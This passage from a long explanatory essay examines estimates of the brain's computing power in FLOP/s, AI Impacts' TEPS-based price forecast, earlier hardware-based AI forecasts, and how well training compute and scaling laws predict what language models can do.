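Even if the ratio were the same in every machine measured, it might not hold for other systems. Reynolds illustrates this problem with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far fits the rule that emeralds are green, but also the rule that emeralds examined up to now are green and later ones will be blue. Similarly, AI Impacts' results from eight machines fit both the rule that large computers manage about 1.9 GTEPS per TFLOP/s and the rule that only Blue Gene/Qs and a few of their contemporaries do. The rules make different predictions for Frontier, and adding more Blue Gene/Qs to the sample would not have helped to choose between them.

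Choosing requires an explanation of the ratio that also applies to the new case. A plausible explanation for the eight machines is that engineers with similar components and customers arrived at similar designs, but this doesn't apply to brains. Christiano's argument about balanced budgets is the best candidate because it does apply to brains. However, it predicts a balance of energy between operations and messages, and nobody knows the rates at which neurons convert energy into either.

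Testing the ratio on the brain would require an estimate of the brain's FLOP/s that did not use the ratio. The estimates that AI Impacts collected from other authors run from 10^12 to 10^28 FLOP/s, so agreement with one of them is weak evidence for the ratio. Testing it on an unfamiliar kind of computer is more informative. The ratio is accurate to within a factor of two for the graphics processor that AI Impacts looked at, but it fails for a single server at Hunan University. The server has 64 cores, and Graph 500 lists its score as 1,845 GTEPS, nearly as high as Tianhe-2's, on a graph about a thousandth of the size. The 2015 ratio implies that the server performs about 970 TFLOP/s, but it would perform only about 10 TFLOP/s even if each of its cores were as fast as one of LineShine's.

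That is an error of at least a hundredfold between two digital computers running the same benchmark. An error as large or larger would not be surprising for a brain, so the conversion's range should be several orders of magnitude wider than the published one. The same three conditions apply to effective compute, which converts improvements in AI algorithms into an equivalent amount of arithmetic.

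### The 2015 price forecast

AI Impacts also used the ratio to forecast prices. Grace wrote in 2015 that brain-level TEPS would probably cost less than $100 an hour in 7 to 14 years, or between 2022 and 2029.

AI Impacts started with the supercomputer Sequoia. It spread the machine's $250 million price over five years and added electricity at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, for a total of about $6,100 an hour. Sequoia performed 23,751 GTEPS, so each GTEPS cost $0.26 an hour. The other four machines with known prices ranged from $0.09 to $1.13 after a correction for unused cores, and an iPad also cost $0.26. At Sequoia's price, brain-level TEPS would have cost between $4,700 and $166,000 an hour.

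The forecast also needed a rate at which the price of TEPS would fall. Graph 500 was too new to show a trend, but the FLOP/s that a dollar buys had grown tenfold about every four years for a quarter of a century. If the ratio of TEPS to FLOP/s is constant, TEPS must get cheaper at the same rate. The low estimate then falls below $100 after about 7 years and the high one after about 13, close to Grace's figures.

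The forecast had not come true on the leading machine by the early date. The 2022 Graph 500 list gives Fugaku's performance as 102,955 GTEPS and its power consumption as 15 megawatts. At 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, the share of Fugaku needed to match the low estimate for the brain would have used about $130 of electricity an hour, not counting the cost of the computer itself. Cheaper machines may have existed, since the list does not rank computers by cost.

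The H100 cluster provides a later test of the forecast, which implied that by November 2025 a GTEPS-hour would cost 0.06 cents, about 1/420 of the 2015 price. Neither Graph 500 nor NVIDIA gives the cluster's power consumption, but TOP500 reports about 68 GFLOP/s (billion FLOP/s) per watt for the most efficient H100 systems. At that efficiency, electricity alone would cost 0.06 cents per GTEPS-hour, so the forecast would hold only if the hardware were free.

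Suppose instead that each chip, with its share of the servers and network, cost $30,000. By AI Impacts' method, a GTEPS-hour would then cost about 1.4 cents, one-eighteenth of the 2015 price, and brain-level TEPS would cost between $260 and $9,100 an hour. Newer chips should do better than the H100, but the price would have to fall another 90-fold to reach $100 an hour at the high estimate by 2029.

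The ratio accounts for only part of the forecast's error. On the same assumptions, the price of a 64-bit TFLOP/s for an hour fell by a factor of about 21 between Sequoia and the H100 cluster, nearly the same as the fall in the price of TEPS. The ratio therefore held fairly well on this machine, but prices fell more slowly than forecast. Counting arithmetic in mixed precision reverses this result. ABCI 3.0, a Japanese machine built from the closely related H200 chip, is about 16 times faster on the mixed-precision test than on Linpack. A similar gain for the H100 would mean that the price of FLOP/s fell roughly 340-fold, not far short of the forecast, but that the ratio of TEPS to FLOP/s dropped to about 0.08. Grace's forecast needed both a fast fall in price and a steady ratio, and neither way of counting FLOP/s gives both.

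## What "as much computing power as the brain" can mean

AI Impacts' conversion from TEPS is one of many attempts to estimate the brain's computing power in FLOP/s. The results differ by many powers of ten, partly because people are answering different questions. In 2020 Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than thirty experts for Open Philanthropy and compared the main estimation methods. He found that people often describe the brain in FLOP/s but seldom say what they mean by it.

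### Bricks and steel

Carlsmith compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only bridge across the river is made of steel. An engineer might calculate that 100,000 bricks are enough to do the steel's job, though a better design might need far fewer. But nobody can say how many bricks are "equivalent" to the steel bridge without deciding what the two bridges must have in common. Carlsmith identifies four kinds of answer to the same question about brains and finds a problem with each.

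The simplest meaning is the smallest number of FLOP/s with which any program, using any method, could do every cognitive task that a brain can do. The brain is poor evidence about this minimum because evolution may have used a wasteful design. Finding the minimum would require working out how few FLOP/s superintelligent aliens would need. Paul Christiano suspects that the gap between the brain and the minimum is small for some tasks, because he expects the brain to use most of its resources to do at least a few things nearly as efficiently as possible. Carlsmith did not investigate this.

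A second kind of answer requires the program to resemble the brain, but it is hard to decide how closely. Simulating every molecule is surely too much, while keeping only the division of work between the two hemispheres, and doing everything inside each as efficiently as possible, seems too little. Carlsmith uses the example of an old chip, the MOS 6502, running the video game Donkey Kong. Someone who wants to play the game "the way the chip does it" might copy each transistor, each logic gate or only the chip's general layout, and a description of the chip at any of these levels is correct. Requiring the lowest level also fails Christiano's calibration test, as counting transistor switches did.

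Nick Beckstead suggested requiring every state of the program to correspond to a state of the brain, and every step between states to a step in the brain. This rules out the trick with the hemispheres, and Carlsmith thinks something like this requirement might work. The requirement still leaves open how exact the match must be and which operations count as a single step.

The third kind concerns programs that could actually be found by some process, such as human engineering, present-day training methods or a search like evolution. Carlsmith's favourite version is the FLOP/s used by the first human-built systems to do these tasks. That number matters most to AI forecasters, but estimating it requires predicting the course of AI research, and neuroscience can do little to help with that.

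The last kind gives the brain a performance rating, as if it were a computer chip. Counting the brain's "operations" doesn't work, because spikes and the opening and closing of ion channels (the pores in a neuron's membrane) are both operations, and the second happens far more often. Carlsmith prefers to imagine a perfect programmer and ask how many FLOP/s it would take to match anything useful the programmer could make the device do. For a V100, the answer is 10^14 FLOP/s, which matches the chip's rating. For a brain, the answer depends on what counts as programming. Teaching a person through talk and books surely does, but adjusting the neurons directly might turn the brain into a different device.

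### The estimates

The most common method counts spikes arriving at synapses, as AI Impacts did, and estimates how many FLOP each arrival requires. In a shorter account, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), Carlsmith assumes 10^14 to 10^15 synapses and 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, which gives 10^13 to 10^15 arrivals a second. At 1 to 100 FLOP each, these require 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. One FLOP covers the basic effect of a spike, and the rest allow for complications. Computing when each neuron should fire takes another 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron, which for 10^11 neurons adds a further 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

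This method leaves out most of what happens inside a cell. Carlsmith justifies this by arguing that an internal process affects what a person does only if it changes the signals the cell sends to others. Learning is a large source of uncertainty, though some of the changes involved are slow and so might take little computation to model. The range could also be far too low. One group needed a large neural network to predict the behaviour of a single cortical neuron accurately, and using such a network for every neuron would take about 10^21 FLOP/s.

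A second method starts from a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, used the retina, the layer of nerve tissue in the eye that begins to process images. Its million output fibres signal edges and movement about ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take 10^9 instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, which gives 10^14 instructions a second.

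To estimate the brain's computing power, Carlsmith multiplies Moravec's retina figure by 10^3 to 10^6, depending on whether the comparison uses mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy. But the retina does more than detect edges and movement. It also adapts to changes in light and can signal when something expected does not appear. Neural networks that predict the firing of the retina's output cells might need 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s for a whole retina, which would raise the estimate for the brain to between 10^16 and 10^20 FLOP/s.

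Carlsmith makes a similar estimate from the visual cortex, the region that processes signals from the eyes. An image-recognition network called EfficientNet-B2 uses about 10^9 FLOP per picture, or 10^10 FLOP/s at ten pictures a second. Scaling this up requires guessing what share of the cortex's capacity goes to a comparable task, and how much larger the network would have to be to recognise things as well as people do. Carlsmith calls these guesses "very made-up", and the resulting estimates range from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

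The third method uses physics. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases heat of at least

kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, enough for 7 × 10^21 erasures a second. If every FLOP erases at least one bit, no computer running on the brain's power could exceed 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers to get one 8-bit result erases eight bits, which lowers the limit to about 10^21, and the roughly 500 erasures in a present-day multiplier circuit lower it to about 10^19.

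This does not strictly limit the FLOP/s needed to match a brain, because a device can in theory compute without erasing anything. Carlsmith relies more on the practical evidence that brains don't compute this way. They are warm and noisy, and a typical spike in the cortex releases more than ten billion times the minimum heat for erasing one bit. Christiano is confident that the brain uses at least ten molecules of ATP, its chemical fuel, for computation equivalent to one FLOP. The brain uses at most about 2 × 10^20 ATP molecules a second, so the limit would be 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s.

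A physical limit can be a very poor guide to what a brain does. *Upper Limit on the Thermodynamic Information Content of an Action Potential* (Street, 2020) applies Landauer's principle to a single spike and calculates an upper limit of about 3.4 × 10^11 bits. Neuroscientists often model a spike as carrying one bit at most. Street concludes that a spike could in principle carry much more, but that isn't evidence that it does.

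Finally, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated in 2008 how much computing power it would take to emulate a brain, meaning to copy its workings in software. Depending on the level of detail, they put it at 10^18 FLOP/s for a network of spiking neurons, 10^22 for the electrical behaviour of cells, 10^25 if their metabolism is included, and 10^43 for the random behaviour of single molecules. Carlsmith thinks the 10^18 figure is inconsistent with the rest of their chart, since 10^15 components at 10 FLOP each, updated a thousand times a second, would need 10^19.

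| Method | What it estimates | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Counting mechanisms | Modelling the signals between neurons | 10^13–10^17 |
| Retina, from robot vision | Detecting edges and movement, scaled up | 10^12–10^15 |
| Retina, from neural networks | Predicting the firing of cells, scaled up | 10^16–10^20 |
| Visual cortex | Recognising images, scaled up | 10^13–3 × 10^17 |
| Energy | The most that 20 watts allows, at one erasure per FLOP | 7 × 10^21 |
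| Emulation | Copying the brain at three levels of detail | 10^18, 10^22, 10^25 |

### Whether the methods agree

Several of these ranges overlap, and Carlsmith takes the visual cortex figures as weak evidence that 10^13 to 10^17 isn't much too low. Campbell and Fiske wanted convergent evidence to come from different methods of measuring the same trait. Agreement is also stronger evidence when the methods could easily have disagreed. Disagreement was unlikely here, because the two retina ranges together run from 10^12 to 10^20 and would overlap with almost any estimate that anyone takes seriously.

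Comparing the two retina methods is a stricter test, because they use the same organ and the same scaling factors. Their estimates differ by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000. Much of that gap may be due to the difference in tasks, since finding edges is much easier than predicting when particular cells will fire. Carlsmith also suspects that the neural networks are larger than they need to be.

The methods are not very independent either. Most earlier estimates multiply a number of synapses by a firing rate, and differ mainly in the numbers they use. Carlsmith points out that if this approach is wrong, none of them is a good guide. Campbell and Fiske would call agreement between such similar methods reliability, not validity. AI Impacts' figure starts from the same multiplication. The visual cortex estimate has a different starting point, but it relies on guesses uncertain enough to change the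 answer by a factor of 10,000.

The energy method is the most independent, since it uses only the brain's temperature and power supply, but it can only contradict very high estimates. Three of Sandberg and Bostrom's four figures are above its limit. Even at the theoretical minimum of one erasure per FLOP, a computer running the 10^25 emulation would use about 29 kilowatts, more than a thousand times as much as a brain. The limit and these figures can both be right, because simulating a cell's chemistry can take far more computation than the cell performs with it.

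That example shows that these numbers don't test one another, mainly because they estimate different quantities. Emulation and counting mechanisms concern programs that resemble the brain to different degrees. The vision networks show how much computing power engineers have needed so far for one task. Moravec rates minds by the "smallest general-purpose computer needed to mimic their behavior", which is the first of Carlsmith's four meanings, but his calculation uses whatever vision programs existed at the time.

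Carlsmith gives probabilities for only one carefully described case, a program with a unit for every neuron and a connection for every synapse, each doing roughly the job of the original. He puts the chance that such a program needs less than 10^13 FLOP/s at about 15 percent. He gives 30 percent to the range from 10^13 to 10^15, 30 percent to 10^15 to 10^17, 20 percent to 10^17 to 10^21, and 5 percent to anything higher. Even for this case, the range from 10^13 to 10^17 spans a factor of 10,000 and holds only 60 percent of the probability.

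### Neuroscience on a chip

Choosing between 1 and 100 FLOP per spike requires knowing which events in the brain matter. Neuroscientists have methods for finding out, but they can't check the results against a brain they already understand. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore tried the methods on the MOS 6502, a microprocessor that engineers understand completely. They simulated all 3,510 of its transistors as it started up the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

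First they removed transistors one at a time, much as neurologists study the effects of brain damage. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any of the other 385 stopped only some of the games. A researcher who knew nothing about chips might have concluded that some of these transistors were specific to Donkey Kong, although they belong to general-purpose circuits such as adders.

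They then treated each switch from off to on as a spike. Some transistors, like cells in the visual system, were much more active at certain levels of screen brightness, but the ones they examined were not directly related to brightness. Another technique looks for regions whose activity helps predict later activity elsewhere. It found some real connections, but in Pitfall it missed that the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic, influences the chip's other small memories.

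Jonas and Kording also had a complete wiring diagram, which nobody has for a human brain. With it they could run the chip's programs exactly, but analysing the diagram did not reveal how the chip computes. This partly supports estimates based on mechanisms, because it shows that people can copy a system without understanding it. But the simulation ran too slowly to play the games for any reasonable time, even on computers vastly more powerful than a chip from the 1970s. Rating the chip by the computing power needed to simulate its transistors would therefore have greatly overestimated its power, and an estimate based on spikes may overestimate the brain's power in the same way.

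Jonas and Kording warn against generalising from chips to brains. A neuron has far more inputs than a transistor, and they suggest that removing transistors might have been more informative if the chip had run simpler programs that each used one kind of computation. But the chip should have been easier to understand than a brain, because it had one type of transistor and no randomness, and researchers had full access to every part. The worm *C. elegans* is a similar case. It has only 302 neurons, and researchers have had a map of their connections since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of conditions.

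### Ten bits per second

The brain looks very different when people rate it by what it achieves. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates how many bits of information people take in or act on each second. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with both answers equally likely. A fast typist writes 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second.

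Other activities give similar rates. A champion at solving Rubik's cubes blindfolded studied the cube for 5.5 seconds before solving it. The cube has about 2^65 arrangements, so he took in about 65 bits, or 12 bits a second. People memorise binary digits at 5 bits a second and recognise objects at 30 to 50. Zheng and Meister take 10 as typical and contrast it with the billion or so bits a second that reach the senses.

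| What someone counts | Rate |
|---|---|
| Choices in a person's behaviour | about 10 bits a second |
| Signals from one cortical neuron | about 10 bits a second |
| Signals from the colour-sensitive cells of one eye | about 1.6 × 10^9 bits a second |
| Spikes arriving at synapses | 10^13–10^15 a second |
| Bit erasures that the brain's energy allows | 7 × 10^21 a second |

According to the first two rows, a whole person has the same computing power as a single neuron. Every row is a reasonable answer to some question, but "how powerful is the brain?" is too vague to show which question is meant.

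The behavioural figure also depends on what counts as a choice. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that pressing a different key counts because it changes the outcome of the task, but small differences in how someone presses it do not. Even for a single activity, the figure changes with the unit counted. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025) puts speech at about 39 bits a second counted by sounds and about 13 counted by words. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist, told The New York Times (2024) that including the unconscious signals for standing and walking would give a "vastly higher bit rate", although he found the argument convincing for conscious tasks.

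The range is equally wide for memory. Storing the strength of every synapse would take about 50 terabytes, according to Zheng and Meister. But a person who learned at a champion's rate, day and night for a century, would acquire less than 4 gigabytes, and the genome adds less than 1. A V100 chip holds about 30 gigabytes, six times the memory needed for what a person inherits and learns. Carlsmith calculates that storing the synapses would take 3,000 to 30,000 V100s. That many chips would perform 3 × 10^17 to 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s, so matching computers to the brain by synaptic memory would give the brain a far higher rating than Carlsmith's best guess of 10^15 FLOP/s.

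Bits per second, like FLOP/s, do not measure ability. By the calculation used for the typist, a language model that writes 50 words a second produces 250 bits a second, 25 times the typist's rate, even if it writes nonsense. Zheng and Meister nevertheless expect machines to excel at every task people now do, "simply because their computing power doubles every two years". They assume, as forecasters have since the 1970s, that ability follows from computing power.

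### Forecasts from hardware

Moravec (2004) recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that most AI researchers in the early 1970s thought computers were already fast enough. His adviser, John McCarthy, held that only theoretical breakthroughs were missing. Moravec was working on robot vision and could see that the laboratory's mainframe was much too slow even for that. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), he put the gap between computers and brains at a factor of one million. He wrote that engineers could close the gap in ten years and that machines might equal people "perhaps by the next decade", but machines did not equal people by then.

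Later forecasts allowed more time. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, expected cheap machines to have the necessary power in the 2020s. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, used several estimates of the brain's processing power to make the case for expecting superhuman AI by about 2033. In Forbes' *Long Live AI* (2005), Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, put the brain's equivalent at 10^16 calculations a second and said this would cost $1,000 by around 2020. In Edge's *The Singularity*, he uses 2 × 10^16. Computerwoche, a German trade paper, gives his dates as 2025 for simulating an entire brain and 2030 for machines that match human intelligence in range and subtlety. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* quotes his prediction that by the end of the 2020s computers would pass the Turing test, which requires conversing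 indistinguishably from people.

Supercomputers reached these speeds early. When Kurzweil spoke to Forbes, IBM's Blue Gene/L could already perform 10^14 calculations a second, Moravec's figure for a brain. IBM's Roadrunner passed 10^15 FLOP/s in 2008, and Japan's K computer passed 10^16 in 2011. AI systems at the time could not hold an open-ended conversation, write useful software from a description or recognise the contents of ordinary photographs as reliably as people can.

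In 2020 a V100 cost about $10,000, so $1,000 bought roughly 10^13 FLOP/s, a thousandth of what Kurzweil had predicted. Consumer chips offered more computing power per dollar, but not enough to close the gap. Moravec's forecast was more accurate, since by then a single chip performed 10^14 FLOP/s.

The forecasts of ability have also been more accurate than their critics expected. Carlsmith's examples of what a brain can do include solving a complex software problem within an hour and getting a perfect score in the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students. By late 2026 AI systems could routinely solve such software problems and had solved mathematical problems far harder than the Putnam's. Kurzweil's date for matching human intelligence and Bostrom's for exceeding it no longer look too early, at least for work that people do at a computer. However, the simulated brain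 that Kurzweil expected by 2025 did not appear.

These successes are weak evidence that matching the brain's hardware predicts ability. A forecaster can choose whether parity means the largest supercomputer or $1,000 worth of chips, and the choice moves the date by more than a decade. An error in the brain's rating has little effect on the date. If the FLOP/s that a dollar buys grow tenfold every four years, as AI Impacts found for the period before 2015, a rating that is ten times too high delays the forecast by only four years. Moravec's and Kurzweil's ratings differ by a factor of 100, which changes the forecast by eight years at that rate. A roughly correct date therefore lends little support to either rating. There is also only one arrival of human-level AI to predict, so nobody can calculate a correlation.

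Training explains much of the delay between supercomputers reaching the brain's supposed speed and the arrival of today's AI systems. Training a system takes far more computation than running it afterward. AlphaGo Zero played about five million games against itself to learn the board game Go. A training run of 10^25 FLOP would take 317 years on a machine like Roadrunner. Faster hardware helped produce today's AI systems, as Moravec expected, but mainly by making such training possible. Nothing special happened when a computer reached the speed of a brain. McCarthy may still have been right in principle, since nobody knows what the best possible program could do on an old mainframe.

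### Enough, given the right software

Carlsmith claims much less than these forecasters, concluding that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to do what a brain does, given enough memory and bandwidth and the right software, which may be very hard to create. Carlsmith puts the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is necessary below 10 percent. Carlsmith also says that 10^15 FLOP/s is not the brain's "equivalent" and that having a computer that fast doesn't mean human-level AI is near.

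This makes the estimate a bound on how much computing power is enough, not on how much is necessary. It doesn't rule out human-level thought on a slower computer, and a faster one could still fail for lack of the right software. It does suggest that if a machine with 10^15 FLOP/s can't match a person, a shortage of FLOP/s is probably not the reason.

The claim assumes the right software, so almost no failure can refute it. Even if a thousand programs fall short on a 10^15 FLOP/s machine, the right one may still be undiscovered. But a single program that does a task on that machine proves that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough for that task. Carlsmith asks about each task separately, so researchers can check the answer one task at a time.

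Language models have begun to provide such checks. For each token (a word or part of a word) it writes, a model does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter it uses. A model that uses 100 billion parameters per token and writes 50 tokens a second therefore performs about 10^13 FLOP/s, and many capable models use fewer parameters. When such a model does a task as well as a skilled person and at least as quickly, a hundredth of Carlsmith's budget is enough for that task. For tasks that no AI system can yet do, the budget still depends on estimates of what neurons and synapses contribute.

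## How well training compute predicts what an AI model can do

Carlsmith's estimate concerns the speed of the machine that runs a mind. Most forecasts and rules about AI models instead use training compute, the total FLOP used to train a model. Researchers can check training compute against the test scores of thousands of models, which nobody can do with a comparison to the brain. The introduction to *AI in 2030*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, begins, "Compute scaling is the key to AI progress." Epoch AI has good reasons for this view. Pilz and colleagues report that the compute used to train the most notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010, and models have improved greatly in that time. But many other things have also changed since 2010, so the best evidence comes from experiments that change only compute.

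### From compute to loss

A language model learns by predicting the next token in a text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts. To calculate the loss, researchers run the model on text it hasn't seen, take the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to each actual next token, and average the results. A loss of 2.3 corresponds to a typical probability of 10 percent, and a loss of 0.69 to 50 percent.

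Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, give a widely used formula, or scaling law, for the loss:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the irreducible loss, which remains however large the model is, because nobody can predict exactly what a writer will say. The other two terms make up the reducible loss, which comes from the limited size of the model and the limited amount of training text. Researchers find E, A, B, α and β by fitting the formula to the results of many training runs.

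Training compute is about 6ND FLOP, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, a model needs two FLOP per parameter to make a prediction, and training takes about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters.

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted the formula in a study usually called Chinchilla, after the model they trained. They estimated E at 1.69, A at 406.4, B at 410.7, α at 0.34 and β at 0.28. With these values, halving the model-size term takes 2^(1/0.34) ≈ 7.7 times as many parameters, and halving the text term takes 2^(1/0.28) ≈ 11.9 times as many tokens. Halving both terms, and so the whole reducible loss, takes 7.7 × 11.9 ≈ 91 times as much compute. The table starts from a small model and halves its reducible loss twice.

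| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Reducible loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10^20 | 0.89 | 2.58 |
| 7.7 billion | 240 billion | 1.1 × 10^22 | 0.45 | 2.14 |
| 59 billion | 2.8 trillion | 1.0 × 10^24 | 0.22 | 1.91 |

If compute grows 4.1-fold a year, developers will have enough compute for another halving about every three years. But the factor of 91 is sensitive to the exponents. If both were a tenth smaller, it would be about 150.

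These experiments support the claim that more compute both predicts and causes lower loss, because the researchers set the compute for each run and keep the training method the same. The loss falls as the formula predicts, and few relationships in AI are as regular.

Even so, a scaling law can fit well and still mislead people about larger models. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues published an earlier law, which implied that developers should spend most of any extra compute on bigger models and relatively little on more text. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, report that later researchers traced the error to the small size of Kaplan's models, parameters left out of the count, and a detail of the training schedule. Following the law wastes almost no compute within the range Kaplan tested. The waste grows with scale, although Gundlach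 and colleagues estimate that it is below tenfold for much of the range developers now use.

### From loss to test scores

People want models that can answer questions and write software, and a low loss is only a means to that. To forecast test scores, researchers usually add a second step. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues give its common form, where L is again the loss:

accuracy = a / (1 + exp(−b(L₀ − L))) + d

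The value d is the accuracy a model gets by guessing, and a + d is the highest accuracy it can reach. L₀ is the loss at which accuracy is halfway between the two, and b sets how sharply accuracy rises around that point.

The second step can make steady progress look sudden. On a multiple-choice test with four options, d is 0.25 and a is 0.75. If L₀ is 2.0 and b is 10, the three models in the table would score 25, 40 and 78 percent. A forecaster who had seen only models like the smallest one would see only scores at the level of guessing and could not estimate L₀ or b. Something similar happened with a test of modular arithmetic (arithmetic with remainders). According to Kearns, smaller language models seemed unable to do it, and accuracy began to climb suddenly after about 10^22 FLOP of training.

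Lower loss does not always bring higher test scores. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite studies of image models and language models in which scores levelled off while the loss kept improving. On some benchmarks, scores fall as models get larger, or fall and then rise. Prompting a model to reason step by step has turned some of these downward trends into flat or rising ones. Training compute therefore predicts loss better than it predicts accuracy, even when the developer and the training method stay the same.

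### Comparing models from different developers

Regulators and forecasters usually have to compare models that different companies trained in different years. Kearns describes two formulas for doing so. Owen's, from 2024, uses one curve for every model. On a given benchmark,

log-odds of a correct answer = α + β × log(training compute)

with α and β here standing for a starting level and a slope. Ruan and colleagues, also in 2024, gave each family of models its own starting level and its own slope for converting compute into ability. Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 405B, two sizes of one Meta model, would share the same values, while another company's models would have different ones. Using 77 models, Ruan and colleagues predicted scores on complex tasks more accurately than formulas based on compute or parameters alone. If a single curve were good enough for everyone, the extra values should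 not have helped much.

Training compute correlates strongly with ability across a wide range of models. The Epoch Capabilities Index drew on nearly 40 benchmarks at launch, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Epoch AI reports that general capabilities correlate strongly with both training compute and release date. Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, found the correlation with compute on two individual benchmarks.

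Release date complicates this result. If training compute grows 4.1-fold a year, leading models five years apart differ more than a thousandfold in compute. The newer models also benefit from what developers learned in those five years, and a simple correlation counts that benefit as an effect of compute. Denain found that recent models such as DeepSeek-R1, Phi-4 and Mistral Small 3 outperformed older ones trained with the same amount of compute. Comparing models from the same year would remove most of this problem, but it would also narrow the range of compute, which would weaken the correlation.

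Denain had no compute estimate for many of the top-performing models, including OpenAI's o1. In the discussion of the index's launch, one person suggested that compute figures are much scarcer for closed models, especially recent ones. The correlation is therefore based largely on models whose developers publish details, although people mostly want to apply it to the others.

It is also unclear what the index measures. Epoch AI calculated that individual benchmarks have a median correlation of 0.90 with the index, ranging from 0.46 to 0.96. Some of that correlation is automatic because the index is built from those benchmarks. A harder test is whether models that score high on the index do good work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a trial from November 2026 in which Epoch's staff gave six models real tasks from their own jobs. None of the models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra,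 which lead the index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Compute could predict the index very well and still be a poor predictor of whether a model can do a particular job.

### Separating size from ability

High correlations among benchmarks have led some researchers to conclude that language models have a general ability, like the general factor in theories of human intelligence. Ilić and Gignac found a factor that accounted for 66 percent of the variation in scores across 591 models, and named it "Artificial General Ability". Kearns suspected that such factors mostly reflect model size. A larger model tends to do better at everything, so scores on all the benchmarks rise together, and a statistical method that doesn't account for size will produce one large factor.

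Kearns compared the number of parameters in 4,395 models from a public leaderboard with their scores on 19 kinds of question, including logic puzzles, counting objects and detecting sarcasm. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, but two models with the same number of parameters can have trained on very different amounts of text. The logarithm of the parameter count explained at most 52 percent of the variation in scores on any task (recognising a funny change to a name) and as little as 12 percent (a puzzle about who is lying).

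As expected, one factor in an ordinary factor model accounted for 72 percent of the variation that the tasks shared, and the size of the AI models explained 47 percent of the differences in that factor. Kearns then fitted a "structured capabilities model", in which size affects several abilities and these abilities produce the scores, with some error. It also replaces the straight line between ability and score with a logistic curve. In this model, the three largest factors accounted for 41, 36 and 14 percent. The first covers simple counting and parsing, which improve early as AI models grow. The second covers tasks such as sarcasm and judging causes, and the third covers long chains of reasoning that mostly the largest AI models can manage.

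The results don't fully support Kearns's conclusion that the general factor is an illusion produced by size, because the comparison adds the logistic curve and information about size at the same time. Kearns also fitted a version with the curve but without size, and its three largest factors accounted for 41, 37 and 14 percent. The curve alone was apparently enough to break up the dominant factor. Adding size improved two measures of fit that penalize complexity but made other measures of fit slightly worse. When Kearns removed the effect of size, the average correlation between tasks fell only from 0.64 to 0.48, so size doesn't fully explain why models that are good at one task tend to be good at others.

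Duplicate models may be one of those reasons. Ilić and Gignac cut an earlier version of the leaderboard from 3,862 models to 591, partly to remove redundant ones. Kearns left out only the models with missing results.

In the same study, Kearns also tested how well model scores can be predicted. He hid one task at a time, estimated each model's abilities from the other 18, fitted a formula to the lowest-scoring 80 percent of models and predicted the scores of the top 20 percent. The average squared error was 3.56 using size alone, 1.47 using a method based on Ruan's and 1.16 using the structured model. The difference between the last two could easily be chance (p = 0.64), but both had less than half the error of size alone. A model's scores on other tests are therefore a better guide to how it will do on a new test than its parameter count.

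### What training compute leaves out

The formula 6ND counts tokens regardless of their content, so training a model on spam can take as much compute as training it on textbooks. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better data selection gives at most a threefold gain, but they call the estimate highly uncertain. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues note that when loss fails to predict test accuracy, measures of how well the training data match the task have sometimes predicted it better.

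Distillation also makes training compute a worse predictor of what a model can do. A developer has a strong model write answers and trains a smaller model on them. If the strong model took 10^26 FLOP to train and the small one took 10^24, the small model's official total is 10^24, even though it also benefits from the larger computation. Microsoft trained Phi-4, one of the models that beat older ones in Denain's comparison, partly on text that a larger model had written, so its advantage is not entirely due to better algorithms. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics chip lag the frontier by a year or less. Distillation probably helps keep that gap small, along with better training methods.

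After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. In one method, the model writes out its reasoning, a program checks the final answer, and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* says this method has probably produced the largest single jump in AI performance of the last few years. Adding its FLOP to a model's total training compute doesn't make the total a reliable predictor of what the model can do, because there is no reason to expect a FLOP of this training to improve a model as much as a FLOP of text prediction.

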